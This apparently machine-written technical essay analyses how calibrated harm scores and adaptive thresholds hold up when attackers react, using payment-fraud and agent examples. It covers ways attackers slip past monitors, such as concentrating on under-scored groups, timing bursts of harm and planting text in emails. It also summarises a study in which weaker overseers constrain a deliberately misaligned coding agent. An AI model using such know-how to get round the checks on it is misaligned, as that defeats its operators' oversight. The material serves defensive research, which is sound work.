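The other point is weaker than it seems. In the two-target example, the defender doesn't know what the attacker's research will reveal, but can still work out that the attacker will choose B with probability 0.6 and A with probability 0.4. These are ordinary conditional probabilities, which Ezell and colleagues defend, and the defender only has to know that research on B is possible to calculate them. Brown and Cox agree that a defender can model the attacker's future information, and say the mistake is to ask an expert for a number without doing so. The disagreement is therefore about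 a defender who doesn't know what research is possible. A strict Bayesian would assign probabilities to that too, while Brown and Cox would keep the whole set.

The two sides also disagreed about how good existing forecasts were. The letter cited a US military system for forecasting political crises, which had to reach 80 percent accuracy and 70 percent precision. In reply, Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of that system, which found that naive models could come close to these figures using past events and a few facts such as population size and terrain. A model that only repeats the past will miss every new conflict and every ending of an old one. A detector that scores every input zero gets a low pooled calibration error in much the same way.

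### Forecasting the attacker from his aims

Adversarial risk analysis is meant to give the defender a usable attack probability without asking an expert to guess it. The defender assumes the attacker will pick the option with the highest expected value for him. Since she doesn't know exactly what he values or believes, she describes both with probability distributions, draws many possible attackers from them, and works out what each one would do. The estimated probability of an attack is the share of these simulated attackers who choose it.

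Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, illustrate this with a decision on whether to put undercover marshals on all flights over the US. The defender thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the threat comes from one class of terrorist and a 20 percent chance that it comes from another. In 10,000 simulated draws, the first class attempted a hijacking 84 percent of the time and the second 39 percent, so the forecast is

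$$0.8 \times 0.84 + 0.2 \times 0.39 = 0.75.$$

Marshals cut a hijacker's chance of success from 80 to 10 percent. On the defender's scale of 0 to 100, the expected value is 74 with marshals and 45.9 without them.

All these inputs are invented, but the defender can use the method to test how much they matter. If $q$ is the probability of an attempt, the expected value is $80 - 8q$ with marshals and $100 - 72q$ without. The marshals are worth using whenever $q$ is above about 31 percent, so the forecast of 75 percent could be more than twice the true figure without changing the decision.

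The same test on the two-target example shows when a forecast and a minimax rule recommend different choices. Let $r$ be the probability that the attacker can research B, ignoring the case where he can research both. Protecting B alone then leads to $60{,}000 + 120{,}000r$ expected deaths, and protecting both leads to $120{,}000 + 24{,}000r$. These are equal at $r = 0.625$, so a defender who thinks $r$ is lower should protect B alone. The minimax rule would have her protect both even if she thought research on B was very unlikely. Her choice therefore depends on how far she trusts her estimate of $r$, which was the original dispute, but she can now compare that estimate with a specific threshold.

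Attackers can also draw conclusions from a defence they can see. In another of Rios and Rios Insua's examples, the defender has secretly divided her resources equally between two sites, but she thinks the attacker believes site 1 has more, and she knows he will see any resources she moves. She does best by moving 15 percent of the total from site 1 to site 2, because this fits his existing belief. He then attacks site 2, which now has 65 percent of the resources, with a probability of 94 percent. The chance of stopping him rises from 50 to about 63 percent. But if she is wrong about his beliefs, she has weakened the site he will attack.

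This reasoning can go on without end, since the attacker may think about what the defender thinks he will do. Rios and Rios Insua stop when the defender has no more information to add, put an uninformative distribution at that level, and check whether the answer is sensitive to it. They prefer this to standard game theory, which usually assumes that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, or at least that both share the same probabilities for them. They assume that attackers are rational, citing research on terrorist behaviour. They concede that real problems, with hundreds of possible decisions, could become too hard to compute.

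Defender-attacker-defender models add a last move, in which the defender limits the damage. The defender works backwards, first finding the best recovery for each defence and attack outcome, then the attacker's best choice given that recovery, and finally the best defence. Suppose a fraudster can steal $10,000 by bank transfer or $2,000 in gift cards, and the payment service can recall nine in ten transfers but no gift cards. The transfer is worth $1,000 to him on average, so he would do better to steal the gift cards. An operator who looked only at payment size would guard the transfers first.

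### Games between classifiers and attackers

*Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) credits Dalvi and colleagues with pioneering the study of classifiers in the presence of an adversary. In the game they described in 2004, the attacker can change the features of a harmful input but incurs a penalty for each change, so he makes changes only if getting past the classifier is worth more than the total penalty. The defender predicts which changes the attacker would find worthwhile and adjusts the classifier to expect them.

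Suppose a fraudulent invoice would earn $100 and scores 0.3, above a threshold of 0.1. The same invoice would score 0.05 if it came from an account with a year of honest history. Fraudsters can buy such accounts for $40 and will do so, so the defender should raise the scores of invoices from old accounts. If the accounts cost $150, no rational fraudster would buy one for this purpose, and the defender could leave the scores alone. The score an input should get therefore depends partly on how much it costs to fake.

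As Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, point out, each player in this game adapts only once. They instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side would gain by departing alone. An attacker who sends a pattern $v$ to a classifier $c$ receives

$$U^A(v, c) = R(v) - c_d\,\mathbf{1}[c(v) = 1],$$

where $R(v)$ is his reward, which he keeps even if the defender detects him, and $c_d$ is what detection costs him, for example the loss of the account. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains but also pays for false alarms, which do the attacker no good. The two are therefore not exact opponents. Earlier work had often assumed that they were, which Dritsoula and colleagues consider too pessimistic.

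They prove that the defender must randomise. She should do this by switching between thresholds on the attacker's reward, not the probability of harm. A small example shows why randomising helps. A fraudster with a hijacked account can send a payment of $200, $500 or $800, and detection costs him $1,000. The operator flags the payments at random in the following proportions.

| Payment | Share flagged | Fraudster's expected net gain |
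|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0% | $200 |
| $500 | 30% | $500 − $300 = $200 |
| $800 | 60% | $800 − $600 = $200 |

The attacker can't expect to net more than $200, whatever amount he sends. A fixed rule that flagged every payment of $500 or more would hold him to the same $200, but it would also flag every honest payment of $500 or $800. Flagging only $800 payments would let him take $500 every time. The exact equilibrium also depends on the cost of a false alarm and on how common attackers are. If flagging also stopped the payment, the operator would need to flag only 20 percent of the $500 payments and a third of the $800 ones.

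The protection comes from what an attacker loses when he is detected. The model assumes the fraudster keeps the money, so if he could replace a lost account for $100, he would net $700 from an $800 payment even if the operator was certain to flag it. Searching some airport passengers closely at random works for a similar reason, since a caught terrorist can't simply try again.

At equilibrium, the attacker copies the distribution of normal behaviour, but only over the patterns with the highest payoffs. For a harm estimator, this corresponds to the case of the hijacked accounts. The results also assume that both players know the same payoffs and the same distribution of normal behaviour. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) object in *Adversarial classification* that such common knowledge is unrealistic in security, and they apply adversarial risk analysis to classifiers instead.

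### Calibration on the traffic that the scores produce

In all these games, the classifier changes the inputs, and the new inputs require a different classifier. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of this kind of loop. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the distribution it describes. In the paper's example, a bank thinks an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Fraud scores tend to have the opposite effect. A high score leads the operator to block a kind of request, fraudsters give up on it, and the harm rate falls below the score. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) counts adversarial attacks as a case of performative prediction.

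If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the traffic that follows from deploying the model is a distribution $D(\theta)$. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average loss $\ell$ on that traffic:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z; \theta).$$

Retraining such a model on its own traffic would produce the same model. Perdomo and colleagues describe its predictions as calibrated against the outcomes that follow from acting on them, rather than against past outcomes as in ordinary calibration. Such an estimator may still let through a great deal of harm, even though a check that includes the attackers' response seems to be what a defender wants.

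Suppose the payment service receives 96,000 honest requests a month to pay a new supplier. If it allows such requests, fraudsters add 4,000 of their own, and 4 percent of the total is harmful. If it blocks them, nearly all the fraudsters leave, and only about 0.1 percent of the requests it receives are harmful. Now suppose the service blocks requests that score above 0.05, and the estimator gives every new-supplier request a score of 0.04. The requests pass, the fraudsters come, and 4 percent of the requests are harmful. The estimator is calibrated on the traffic that results from its scores, but the service pays out on 4,000 frauds a month.

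Exact calibration keeps the harm rate among passed requests below the threshold, in this case even after attackers react. But the harm to the operator depends on how many frauds pass, and calibration limits only the rate. If honest requests doubled, twice as many frauds could pass without raising the rate.

Lowering the threshold to 3 percent makes calibration worse. A score of 0.04 now blocks the requests, so the fraudsters leave and the score is far too high. After retraining, the score falls to 0.001, the requests pass, the fraudsters return, and the score is far too low. No single score is correct for the traffic it produces, and monthly retraining will swing the score between too high and too low. Any deterministic forecaster has a similar weakness against an opponent who can react to each forecast. Random checks could break the cycle. If reviewing half of these requests at random kept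 away all but 1,000 of the fraudsters, about 1 percent of the requests would be harmful, and an estimator could correctly score them at about 0.01.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and if small changes to the model cause only small enough changes in the data. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining can fail to converge. A threshold violates the condition on the data, because a tiny change in score can move a whole class of requests across it and bring the fraudsters back all at once.

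Choosing a model to minimise the loss on the traffic it induces does not necessarily reduce harm. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively optimal, and show that it can differ from a stable one. The usual loss functions measure errors of prediction, and harm is easy to predict when it is either very rare or very common. With squared error, a correct score for requests that are harmful 4 percent of the time has an expected loss of $0.04 \times 0.96 = 0.0384$. If fraud drove out nearly all the honest requests and the rate reached 99 percent, the expected loss of a correct score would be only 0.0099. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning a pattern from steering the people who produce it. A safeguard has to steer attackers away, and an accurate score doesn't do so unless the operator acts on it.

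### When the attacker's forecasts are the calibrated ones

Researchers have proved that calibration leads to good results in a repeated game, but the calibrated party in that work is the one who responds to the defence. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. Suppose the leader is an operator with enough staff to review only one kind of payment each day, large or small, and the follower is a fraudster who tries one payment a day. He gains $3,000 from a large payment or $1,000 from a small one if the operator isn't reviewing that kind. If she always reviews the large payments, he makes small ones and gains $1,000 a day. Her best strategy is to review the large payments on a random 75 percent of days and the small ones on the rest, which limits him to an average of $750 a day whichever kind he chooses. The leader's best result, here an average loss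 of $750 a day, is called the Stackelberg value.

The standard model assumes the fraudster knows the 75 percent. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) assumes only that he forecasts what the operator will do, responds to his forecasts as well as he can, and learns afterwards what she did. His forecasts must be calibrated in a fairly weak sense. Over the days he chose large payments, his average forecast must approach how often she actually reviewed them, and the same must hold for the days he chose small ones.

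They prove that against such an opponent the leader's long-run average can't exceed the Stackelberg value. She can reach that value in the long run even if she doesn't know at first what he wants. An operator who tried to lull the fraudster with misleading patterns would therefore gain nothing lasting. Earlier work had found that such patterns can benefit the leader against followers who learn in some less demanding ways.

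The fraudster forecasts the operator's reviews, and accurate forecasts help him choose. None of this concerns the calibration of a harm estimator. The theorem gives the operator a target she can learn to reach, but the target may be a poor one. In the example, she still loses $750 a day because she has too few staff to do better.

To use the learning method, the operator must also see what the fraudster did in every round, but a payment service may never find out about some of the frauds it let through. Learning could also take a very long time. One term in the general bound on the operator's shortfall shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/14}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, so halving that term takes more than 16,000 times as many rounds. Haghtalab and colleagues show that the operator can learn faster if the fraudster's forecasts stay calibrated over every stretch of time, so she does better against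 a fraudster who quickly notices when she changes her strategy.

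## Calibration guarantees under declared shifts and adversarial sequences

Ordinary calibration fails once an attacker changes the traffic, but two other forms hold under some attacks. Multicalibration keeps the scores accurate if the operator has listed in advance the groups of inputs attackers will concentrate on. Sequential calibration holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one an attacker chooses, as long as the attacker can't see each score before acting. Both can require far more data than a payment service is likely to have.

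### Calibration on every declared group

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 to make scores as reliable for small demographic groups as for the whole population. The operator declares a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of groups, which may overlap, and the scores have to match the harm rate within each one. Deng, Dwork and Zhang (2023), in *HappyMap*, write the condition as

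$$\bigl|\,E[\,c(f(x),x)\,(f(x)-y)\,]\,\bigr| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } c \in \mathcal{C}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the score, $y$ is 1 for a harmful input and 0 for a harmless one, and $\alpha$ is the tolerance. The function $c$ picks out a group. For example, it could be 1 for requests in group B (the rare email-forwarding requests that the estimator gets wrong) and 0 for all others. It can also weight some inputs more than others, or depend on the score so that the condition covers each score level within a group.

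A small tolerance may still allow a large error within a small group, because the formula averages over all traffic. Group B makes up 1 in 1,000 passed actions, and its requests score 0.00001 but leak a password 1 percent of the time. It adds 0.001 × 0.00999, or about 0.00001, to the average error. An estimator could therefore meet a tolerance of 0.001 while understating group B's risk a thousandfold. To keep the error within group B below 0.001, the operator would need a tolerance of 0.000001.

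Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that multicalibration also protects against covariate shift, a result called universal adaptability. As Wu and colleagues summarise it, the estimator stays calibrated on new traffic if the collection includes the density ratio between the new traffic and the old. The reason is that, if each input keeps its harm probability,

$$E_{\text{new}}[f(x)-y] = E_{\text{old}}[\,w(x)\,(f(x)-y)\,],$$

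where $w$ is the density ratio. The right-hand side is the error on the old traffic, weighted by $w$, and multicalibration limits it to $\alpha$ if $w$ is in $\mathcal{C}$. If $\mathcal{C}$ contains only an approximation $c$, the error on the new traffic is at most $\alpha$ plus the average of $|w-c|$ over the old traffic.

An attacker who sends only group B requests has a density ratio of 1,000 on group B and zero elsewhere. If the operator has declared group B, multicalibration raises group B's score to about 1 percent, and a threshold below that stops the attack. Suppose instead that the operator has declared only customers' countries and payment sizes, and that group B requests are spread evenly across them. Every declared group then has a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, which matches the score of 0.00001. The estimator is already multicalibrated, so group B's score stays the same and the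 attack still works.

A declared group helps even if it is only roughly right. Suppose the operator declares all requests to forward mail outside the company, and half of these belong to group B while the rest are harmless. The whole group then gets a score of 0.5 percent. The general bound is useless here because the average of $|w-c|$ is 1, but the estimator now understates the attacker's success rate by a factor of 2 instead of 1,000. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) likewise finds that the protection depends on how well the available functions represent the density ratio.

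Deng and colleagues describe an auditing program that finds groups with inaccurate scores, so the operator doesn't have to guess them all. The program searches $\mathcal{C}$ for a function that violates the condition, corrects the scores in the opposite direction and repeats until it finds no more violations. Each correction reduces a measure of the total error, so the process must end, and the number of corrections grows at most as $1/\alpha^2$. Ye and Li show that the final scores can be accurate on more groups than the auditor searched directly, because the corrections build on one another.

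But the search may be hard. Deng and colleagues leave the computation it requires out of their analysis, and they note that it is at least as difficult as agnostic learning, which means finding the best-fitting rule in noisy data. Improving overall accuracy does not replace the search. In a simulation by Ye and Li, a random forest often predicted better overall than a linear model but had larger errors within some groups.

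### The labels that a small group needs

To measure the risk of group B, the operator might want 1,000 examples. Group B makes up 1 in 1,000 passed actions, so collecting that many would take a million passed actions, or about three days of traffic. About 10 of the 1,000 examples would be harmful, giving a 95 percent interval for the harm rate of roughly 0.5 to 1.8 percent. The operator has to label only those 1,000 examples if it can already recognise group B, but might have to label all million actions if it is still looking for the group.

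Collecting enough examples takes longer for smaller groups. A group that makes up 1 in 100,000 passed actions supplies 100 examples a month, so collecting 1,000 would take ten months, and the traffic may have changed by then. The attacker can write as many such requests as he likes without waiting for honest customers to send them.

Checking many groups also makes it more likely that some will look safe by chance. Suppose the operator collects 1,000 examples from each of 1,000 groups, and every group has a true harm rate of 0.3 percent. In about 50 of the groups, none of the examples will be harmful, and the operator may score those groups at zero. An attacker who tries all the groups will find that some of these 50 pass, and will succeed there 300 times as often as the 1 in 100,000 that the operator quotes. The auditing program can guard against this by requiring more evidence, but it then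 needs more labels for every group.

Correcting a group still leaves its members with a common score, which may be far too low for the riskiest of them. Wu and colleagues prove that, with a rich enough collection of groups, a multicalibrated estimator predicts almost as well as possible under every declared covariate shift, but only if its calibration error is extremely small. For an estimator with $m$ possible scores, the tolerance is $\gamma^6/256m^2$ to keep its squared error within $3\gamma$ of the best achievable. With ten possible scores and an allowed excess of 0.03, the tolerance is about $4 \times 10^{-17}$. Wu and colleagues average the squares of the calibration errors, so this corresponds to a typical error of about $6 \times 10^{-9}$. No realistic number of labels could verify that, and an excess of 0.03 would still be far larger than a harm rate of 1 in 100,000.

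### Attacks that change the outcome and not the input

The proof of universal adaptability assumes that the probability of harm for a given input stays the same after the shift. It doesn't cover the hijacked accounts because their harmful requests look like ordinary ones, which makes the density ratio 1. Any sensible collection of functions already includes the constant function 1, so multicalibration makes no additional correction for this shift.

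Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration by letting the grouping functions depend on the outcome as well as the input. The operator declares a set of possible joint distributions over inputs and outcomes, such as an ordinary month and a month with a wave of fraud, and adds the joint density ratio of each to the collection of grouping functions. If the estimator is multicalibrated over this larger collection, remapping its scores can reduce its squared error by at most $2\sqrt{\alpha}$ in any declared distribution. A given score then means nearly the same thing in all of them.

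Such an estimator has to rely on signals whose relation to harm is stable. Suppose that payments to bank accounts reported by earlier victims are fraudulent 90 percent of the time, and that a wave of fraud makes these payments more common without changing that rate. Requests containing the word "urgent", however, are fraudulent 1 time in 1,000 in an ordinary month and 1 time in 20 during the wave. The estimator can use the reports, but a score based on the word "urgent" would be wrong in at least one of the two periods.

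Wu and colleagues prove that the functions on which a given estimator is multicalibrated form a linear space, so sums and multiples of these functions are in it too. An estimator that handles a wave of fake invoices and a wave of gift-card fraud will therefore also handle any mixture of the two.

Sometimes no stable signal exists. The hijacked accounts raised the harm rate about elevenfold without changing the mix of inputs, so any estimator that receives only those inputs would have the same average score before and after the attack. That average can't match both harm rates, so no such estimator is calibrated in both cases. Even when a stable signal exists, the operator has to know how inputs and outcomes are related in each declared attack, which usually requires labelled examples of that attack.

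### Scores against an attacker who reacts

Sequential calibration drops the assumption that data come from any fixed distribution. In each round, a forecaster announces a score $p_t$ and an attacker chooses the outcome $y_t$, which is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. The forecaster learns only from earlier rounds. The calibration error after $T$ rounds is

$$\operatorname{calerr}(T) = \sum_p \bigl|\,m_T(p) - p\,n_T(p)\,\bigr|,$$

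where $n_T(p)$ is the number of rounds with score $p$ and $m_T(p)$ is the number of those rounds that ended in harm. The forecaster succeeds if this error grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average error per round goes to zero.

A counterexample by Dawid and Oakes from the 1980s shows that no deterministic forecaster can always be calibrated. Suppose the attacker does harm exactly when the score is below 0.5. The harm rate is then 100 percent for scores below 0.5 and zero for all others, so the score is wrong by at least 0.5 in every round, whatever method the forecaster uses. An attacker who knows the method doesn't need to see the score, because he can calculate it from the past rounds.

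Calibration also fails against an attacker who does harm exactly when the score is below an operator's threshold of 0.001, though the operator can keep the error small. If every action scored 0.001, the service would block all of them and no harm would occur. The average error would then stay at 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point, which is a smaller problem than having a service that does nothing.

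Foster and Vohra (1998) showed that a forecaster can avoid the counterexample by choosing scores at random. Suppose the forecaster draws either 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability, and the attacker must decide whether to do harm before the draw. In the long run, harm is about equally common after either score. If the attacker does harm in half the rounds, both scores are wrong by only 0.01. If he does harm more often, both scores are too low, and the forecaster moves to higher ones.

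Calibration guarantees can hold even when the attacker knows a great deal. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich et al., 2024) studies an adaptive adversary who sees all past scores and outcomes. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern et al., 2026) also lets the adversary see the probabilities from which the forecaster will draw the current score. The adversary must not see the score itself before committing to an outcome.

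Real attackers can sometimes break this rule. A dishonest seller who asks the agent to pay for goods can wait until the money arrives before deciding whether to ship them. Once paid, he knows that the score was below the threshold, and he can make exactly those payments harmful by not shipping. Randomising the score does not stop him. It works better against someone who must write the whole attack in advance, such as a third party who plants text in an email, provided the service draws a new score for each attempt.

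### How long sequential calibration takes

Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, explains the classical $T^{2/3}$ rate with a short calculation. The forecaster uses $m$ evenly spaced scores. Rounding to the nearest score can add up to about $1/m$ of error per round, or $T/m$ in total. Learning which scores are too high or too low adds about $\sqrt{mT}$, which grows with $m$ because more scores leave fewer rounds for each. The two terms balance when $m$ is about $T^{1/3}$, which gives a total error of about $T^{2/3}$ and an average error of about $T^{-1/3}$.

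To bring the average error down to the running example's harm rate of 1 in 100,000, the forecaster needs

$$T^{-1/3} = 10^{-5}, \qquad T = 10^{15}$$

rounds. At 10 million actions a month, this would take about 8 million years.

The best known exponent was 2/3 for more than two decades, until Dagan and colleagues proved that a slightly smaller one is possible but did not calculate it. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives the first explicit value, about 0.6629. Dagan and colleagues also proved that an attacker can force an error of at least order $T^{0.54389}$, even without seeing the past scores. The next table applies these rates to the payment service, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

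| Result | Average error | Rounds to reach 1 in 100,000 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical upper bound | $T^{-0.333}$ | $10^{15}$ | 8 million years |
| Upper bound from Dai and Fishelson | $T^{-0.337}$ | $7 \times 10^{14}$ | 6 million years |
| Lower bound from Dagan and colleagues | $T^{-0.456}$ | $9 \times 10^{10}$ | 760 years |

Even a method that matched the lower bound would therefore be far too slow. Some of the faster methods are also impractical to run. The proof by Dagan and colleagues shows that a good forecaster exists but doesn't give an efficient way to compute its scores. Zhang gives a polynomial-time algorithm, but its computation grows as $T^{7/2}\log T$, which is on the order of $10^{26}$ operations for one month of the payment service.

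These bounds depend only on the number of rounds, so they do not improve when harm is rare. If harm is known to stay rare, much simpler methods do better. When each action has a fixed harm probability of 1 in 100,000, a month of traffic contains about 100 harmful actions, give or take 10, so counting them estimates the rate to within about one in a million. Huang and colleagues prove a general bound for fixed probabilities, with an average error of about $T^{-1/2}$. This bound is much weaker than counting here because it also covers events as likely as a fair coin flip.

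Their method can be used without knowing in advance whether the harm probability is fixed, but even small variation soon removes the better rate. When the probability moves between 1 and 11 in 100,000, their bound gains a term of about one percentage point per round. For larger changes, the bound returns to the $T^{-1/3}$ rate. An attacker controls how much the probability varies and has no reason to keep harm rare.

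When harm is rare, a forecaster that always answers zero has a low calibration error, just as the all-zero detector did. If 100 of 10 million actions are harmful, its average error is 1 in 100,000. A worst-case method needs $10^{15}$ rounds to guarantee an error that low. The operator would need a much smaller error to distinguish a useful forecaster from this one, and reaching 1 in a million at the classical rate would take $10^{18}$ rounds.

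Sequential calibration over all traffic doesn't protect group B, which the operator also cares about. Requiring calibration within groups, known as multicalibration, makes the problem harder. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that, for a suitable family of groups, no forecaster can guarantee calibration error below $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. The recent improvements to the exponent therefore can't carry over to multicalibration in general.

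### Adjusting the threshold after each harm

An operator may not need accurate scores if the total amount of harm stays within a limit. Online conformal methods aim at this weaker goal by changing the threshold after each observed outcome. If $\theta_t$ is the current threshold, $\ell_t$ is 1 if the action caused harm and 0 if it didn't, and $\alpha$ is now the target harm rate, the rule is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

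The number $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. With a target of 1 in 100,000 and $\eta = 0.1$, one harmful action lowers the threshold by about 0.1, and it takes about 100,000 harmless actions to raise it back.

Adding up the rule over all rounds gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\ell_t - \alpha) = \frac{\theta_1 - \theta_{T+1}}{\eta}.$$

The threshold starts at 1 or below, and it can't fall below about −0.1 because the service blocks everything once it reaches zero, so no more harm occurs. The right-hand side is therefore at most 11. In a month with 10 million actions, the service allows at most 111 harmful ones, whatever the attacker sends. *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (2022) proves a more general result: the average loss comes within $C/T$ of the target, for some constant $C$, on every sequence.

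This is a far better rate than $T^{-1/3}$, and it needs no randomness. The guarantee holds even if the attacker sees every score and threshold, because it doesn't require any score to be accurate. But the method may have to block nearly everything. Suppose 1 in 1,000 actions is an attack that scores 0.00001, the same as the honest actions around it. No threshold can separate them, so the service can hold harm to 1 in 100,000 actions only by blocking about 99 percent of all actions. Blocking every action from the first day would also meet the target.

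*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses this kind of adjustment to control AI agents. The agent gives each possible action a value, and several overseers, which may be weaker models or simple rules, score the same actions. For each action, the system adds up how far the overseers' scores differ from their scores for a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing. It chooses the action with the highest value after subtracting $\lambda$ times this total. $\lambda$ rises after a harmful outcome and falls slightly after a harmless one.

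They tested the method on coding tasks, where weaker overseers constrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent, and on text games that record unethical choices. The violation rates closely matched the targets. However, because $\lambda$ keeps falling until a violation occurs, a system with a 5 percent target would tend to let through about 5 percent violations, even if a stricter setting could prevent most of them with little downside.

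The guarantee depends on eventual safety, which requires that sufficiently cautious settings keep the average loss low over some fixed number of steps. Overman and Bayati show that their agent always chooses the baseline once $\lambda$ is large enough, but the operator must still ensure that the baseline is safe. For the payment service, a baseline of doing nothing prevents fraud but could leave a customer's insurance premium unpaid.

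A guarantee about averages also permits bursts of harm. If the threshold can rise without limit, a month without any harm adds about 10 to it, and an attacker could get about 110 harmful actions through in a row before the service blocked everything. Capping the threshold at 1 prevents this build-up. With $\eta = 0.1$, any stretch of $n$ actions would then contain at most $\alpha n + 11$ harmful ones. Smaller steps permit longer bursts even with the cap, about 1,000 harmful actions for $\eta = 0.001$. Larger steps shorten the bursts but make the service block more honest customers after each harmful action.

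Haghtalab and colleagues define adaptive calibration, which limits the error over every interval of time, but the limit is looser for shorter intervals. Such a guarantee does little to restrict a fraudster who needs only ten minutes.

The simple rule also counts all harmful actions equally, so an attacker would use the month's allowance on the largest payments. The operator can reduce this problem by making $\ell_t$ proportional to the money lost, up to a maximum.

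### When the operator has to look for harm

Online conformal methods require the outcome of each passed action. If customers report only one fraud in ten, the threshold responds to only a tenth of the harm, so the true fraud rate can settle at ten times the target. If nobody notices a leaked password, the threshold rises as though the action had been harmless. When reports arrive a month late, the attacker has a month before the threshold moves. A competitor could also file false reports to make the service block honest customers.

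Random inspections can replace the missing reports. Suppose staff later inspect 1 percent of passed actions, always recognise harm, and count each harmful action they find as 100. The estimated total is then right on average, provided the attacker doesn't know which actions staff will choose. But with $\eta = 0.1$, finding one harmful action lowers the threshold by 10, and the service blocks everything for up to a month. With $\eta = 0.001$, the threshold falls by only 0.1, but on average the attacker could cause up to about 1,100 harmful actions beyond the target.

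Research on bandits with catastrophes aims to find a better inspection policy. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several actions and normally sees only the chosen action's result. In one version with catastrophes, the learner can have an action inspected before it takes effect. Inspection reveals the action's value and risk but prevents it from earning anything. Without inspection, the action goes ahead and the learner sees neither its value nor its risk. The ideal probability of inspection rises in proportion to the risk of catastrophe until it reaches 100%, so the learner inspects every sufficiently dangerous action.

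In this model, over $T$ actions, the number of inspections and the value lost compared with always using the best single option both grow roughly as $T^{5/6}$. Neither depends on how small a risk the learner will tolerate, even one as low as $10^{-20}$. For 10 million actions, $T^{5/6}$ is about 680,000, so staff would inspect about 7 percent of them, ignoring constants. Cutting that share to 0.7 percent would take a million times as many actions.

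The result assumes that one option never risks catastrophe. It also assumes that the learner can estimate how often each action needs inspection, without ever estimating too low and without overestimating the total by more than a constant factor. A confident miss violates the requirement never to estimate too low. If the learner based its inspections on a score near zero, it would inspect the action only at the minimum rate, which is also about 7 percent in this example, and a catastrophic action would go ahead uninspected about 93 times in 100.

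### Deciding when scores are only partly reliable

An operator who can't obtain full calibration still has to decide how to act on each score. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2026) derives a minimax rule for this case. Under the rule, the operator should choose the actions with the best expected result for the least favourable true harm rates consistent with the calibration properties already established. With full calibration, the operator acts as though every score were correct. If nothing is known about calibration, the operator ignores the scores and takes the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

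They prove that trusting the scores is the minimax choice if the scores satisfy decision calibration, a much weaker property than full calibration that concerns only the choices that depend on the scores. For a service that either passes or blocks an action, decision calibration means that the average score equals the harm rate among the actions it passes, and also among those it blocks. Messoudi and Mansar's extra term, the average amount by which scores understate harm among passed actions, is then zero.

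Suppose passing a harmful action costs the payment service $10,000 and blocking any action costs $1. If the scores are right, the service should pass any action with a harm probability below 1 in 10,000. Passing an action that scores 0.00001 has an expected cost of 10 cents, so the service passes it. Decision calibration justifies this rule even if individual scores are wrong, as long as the errors among the passed actions cancel out.

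An attacker who sends only group B requests also breaks decision calibration. Kiyani and colleagues consider the worst distribution on which the calibration property still holds, and their experiments on two regression datasets use shifts that preserve it. Their cautious rule did better than trusting the scores under those shifts and only slightly worse without them, but they did not test an attacker who breaks the property.

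The operator can allow for such an attacker by widening the set of possible harm rates. If the true rate behind any low score could be as high as 1 percent, passing the action could cost $100 on average, while blocking it costs $1. The minimax rule then blocks every low-scoring action, including those from honest customers. Rothblum and Yona, whose work Kiyani and colleagues cite, instead minimise the worst-case regret, which is the extra cost compared with the best decision for the true rate. In this example, passing a random 1 percent of the low-scoring actions and blocking the rest keeps regret to at most 99 cents, but is hardly more useful to customers than blocking them all.

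The minimax rule would block fewer requests if the operator could put an upper limit on the harm rate for some of them. Suppose the operator had good evidence that payments to suppliers with at least a year of history are harmful at most once in 20,000 cases, even under attack. Letting one through would cost at most 50 cents on average, so the rule would allow these payments and block only the other low-scoring requests. Past harm rates alone aren't enough evidence, because an attacker may hijack one of those suppliers' mailboxes.

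## Upper bounds on harm for every single input

A past harm rate for payments to old suppliers is an average, and an attacker can look for the worst cases behind it. A pointwise bound, which is an upper limit on the harm probability of each single input, doesn't leave any such cases to find. Suppose the operator has a limit $u(x)$ for every input $x$, the true harm probability $r(x)$ never exceeds it, and the service passes only inputs whose limit is below a threshold $t$. If $q(x)$ is the frequency of each input in the attacker's passed traffic, then

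$$R_{\text{attack}} = \sum_x q(x)\,r(x) \le \sum_x q(x)\,u(x) < t$$

for every possible $q$. The density ratio has dropped out, so it doesn't matter how narrowly the attacker concentrates.

An estimator that knew every true harm probability would give the same protection, but upper limits are easier to get because they can be higher than the true probability. Group B's requests leak a password 1 percent of the time, so limits of 1 percent and 5 percent are both valid. A limit of 100 percent is valid for any input, but a service that set it for every input would block them all. The service will lose customers if its limits are too loose, because it will block harmless inputs that have high limits.

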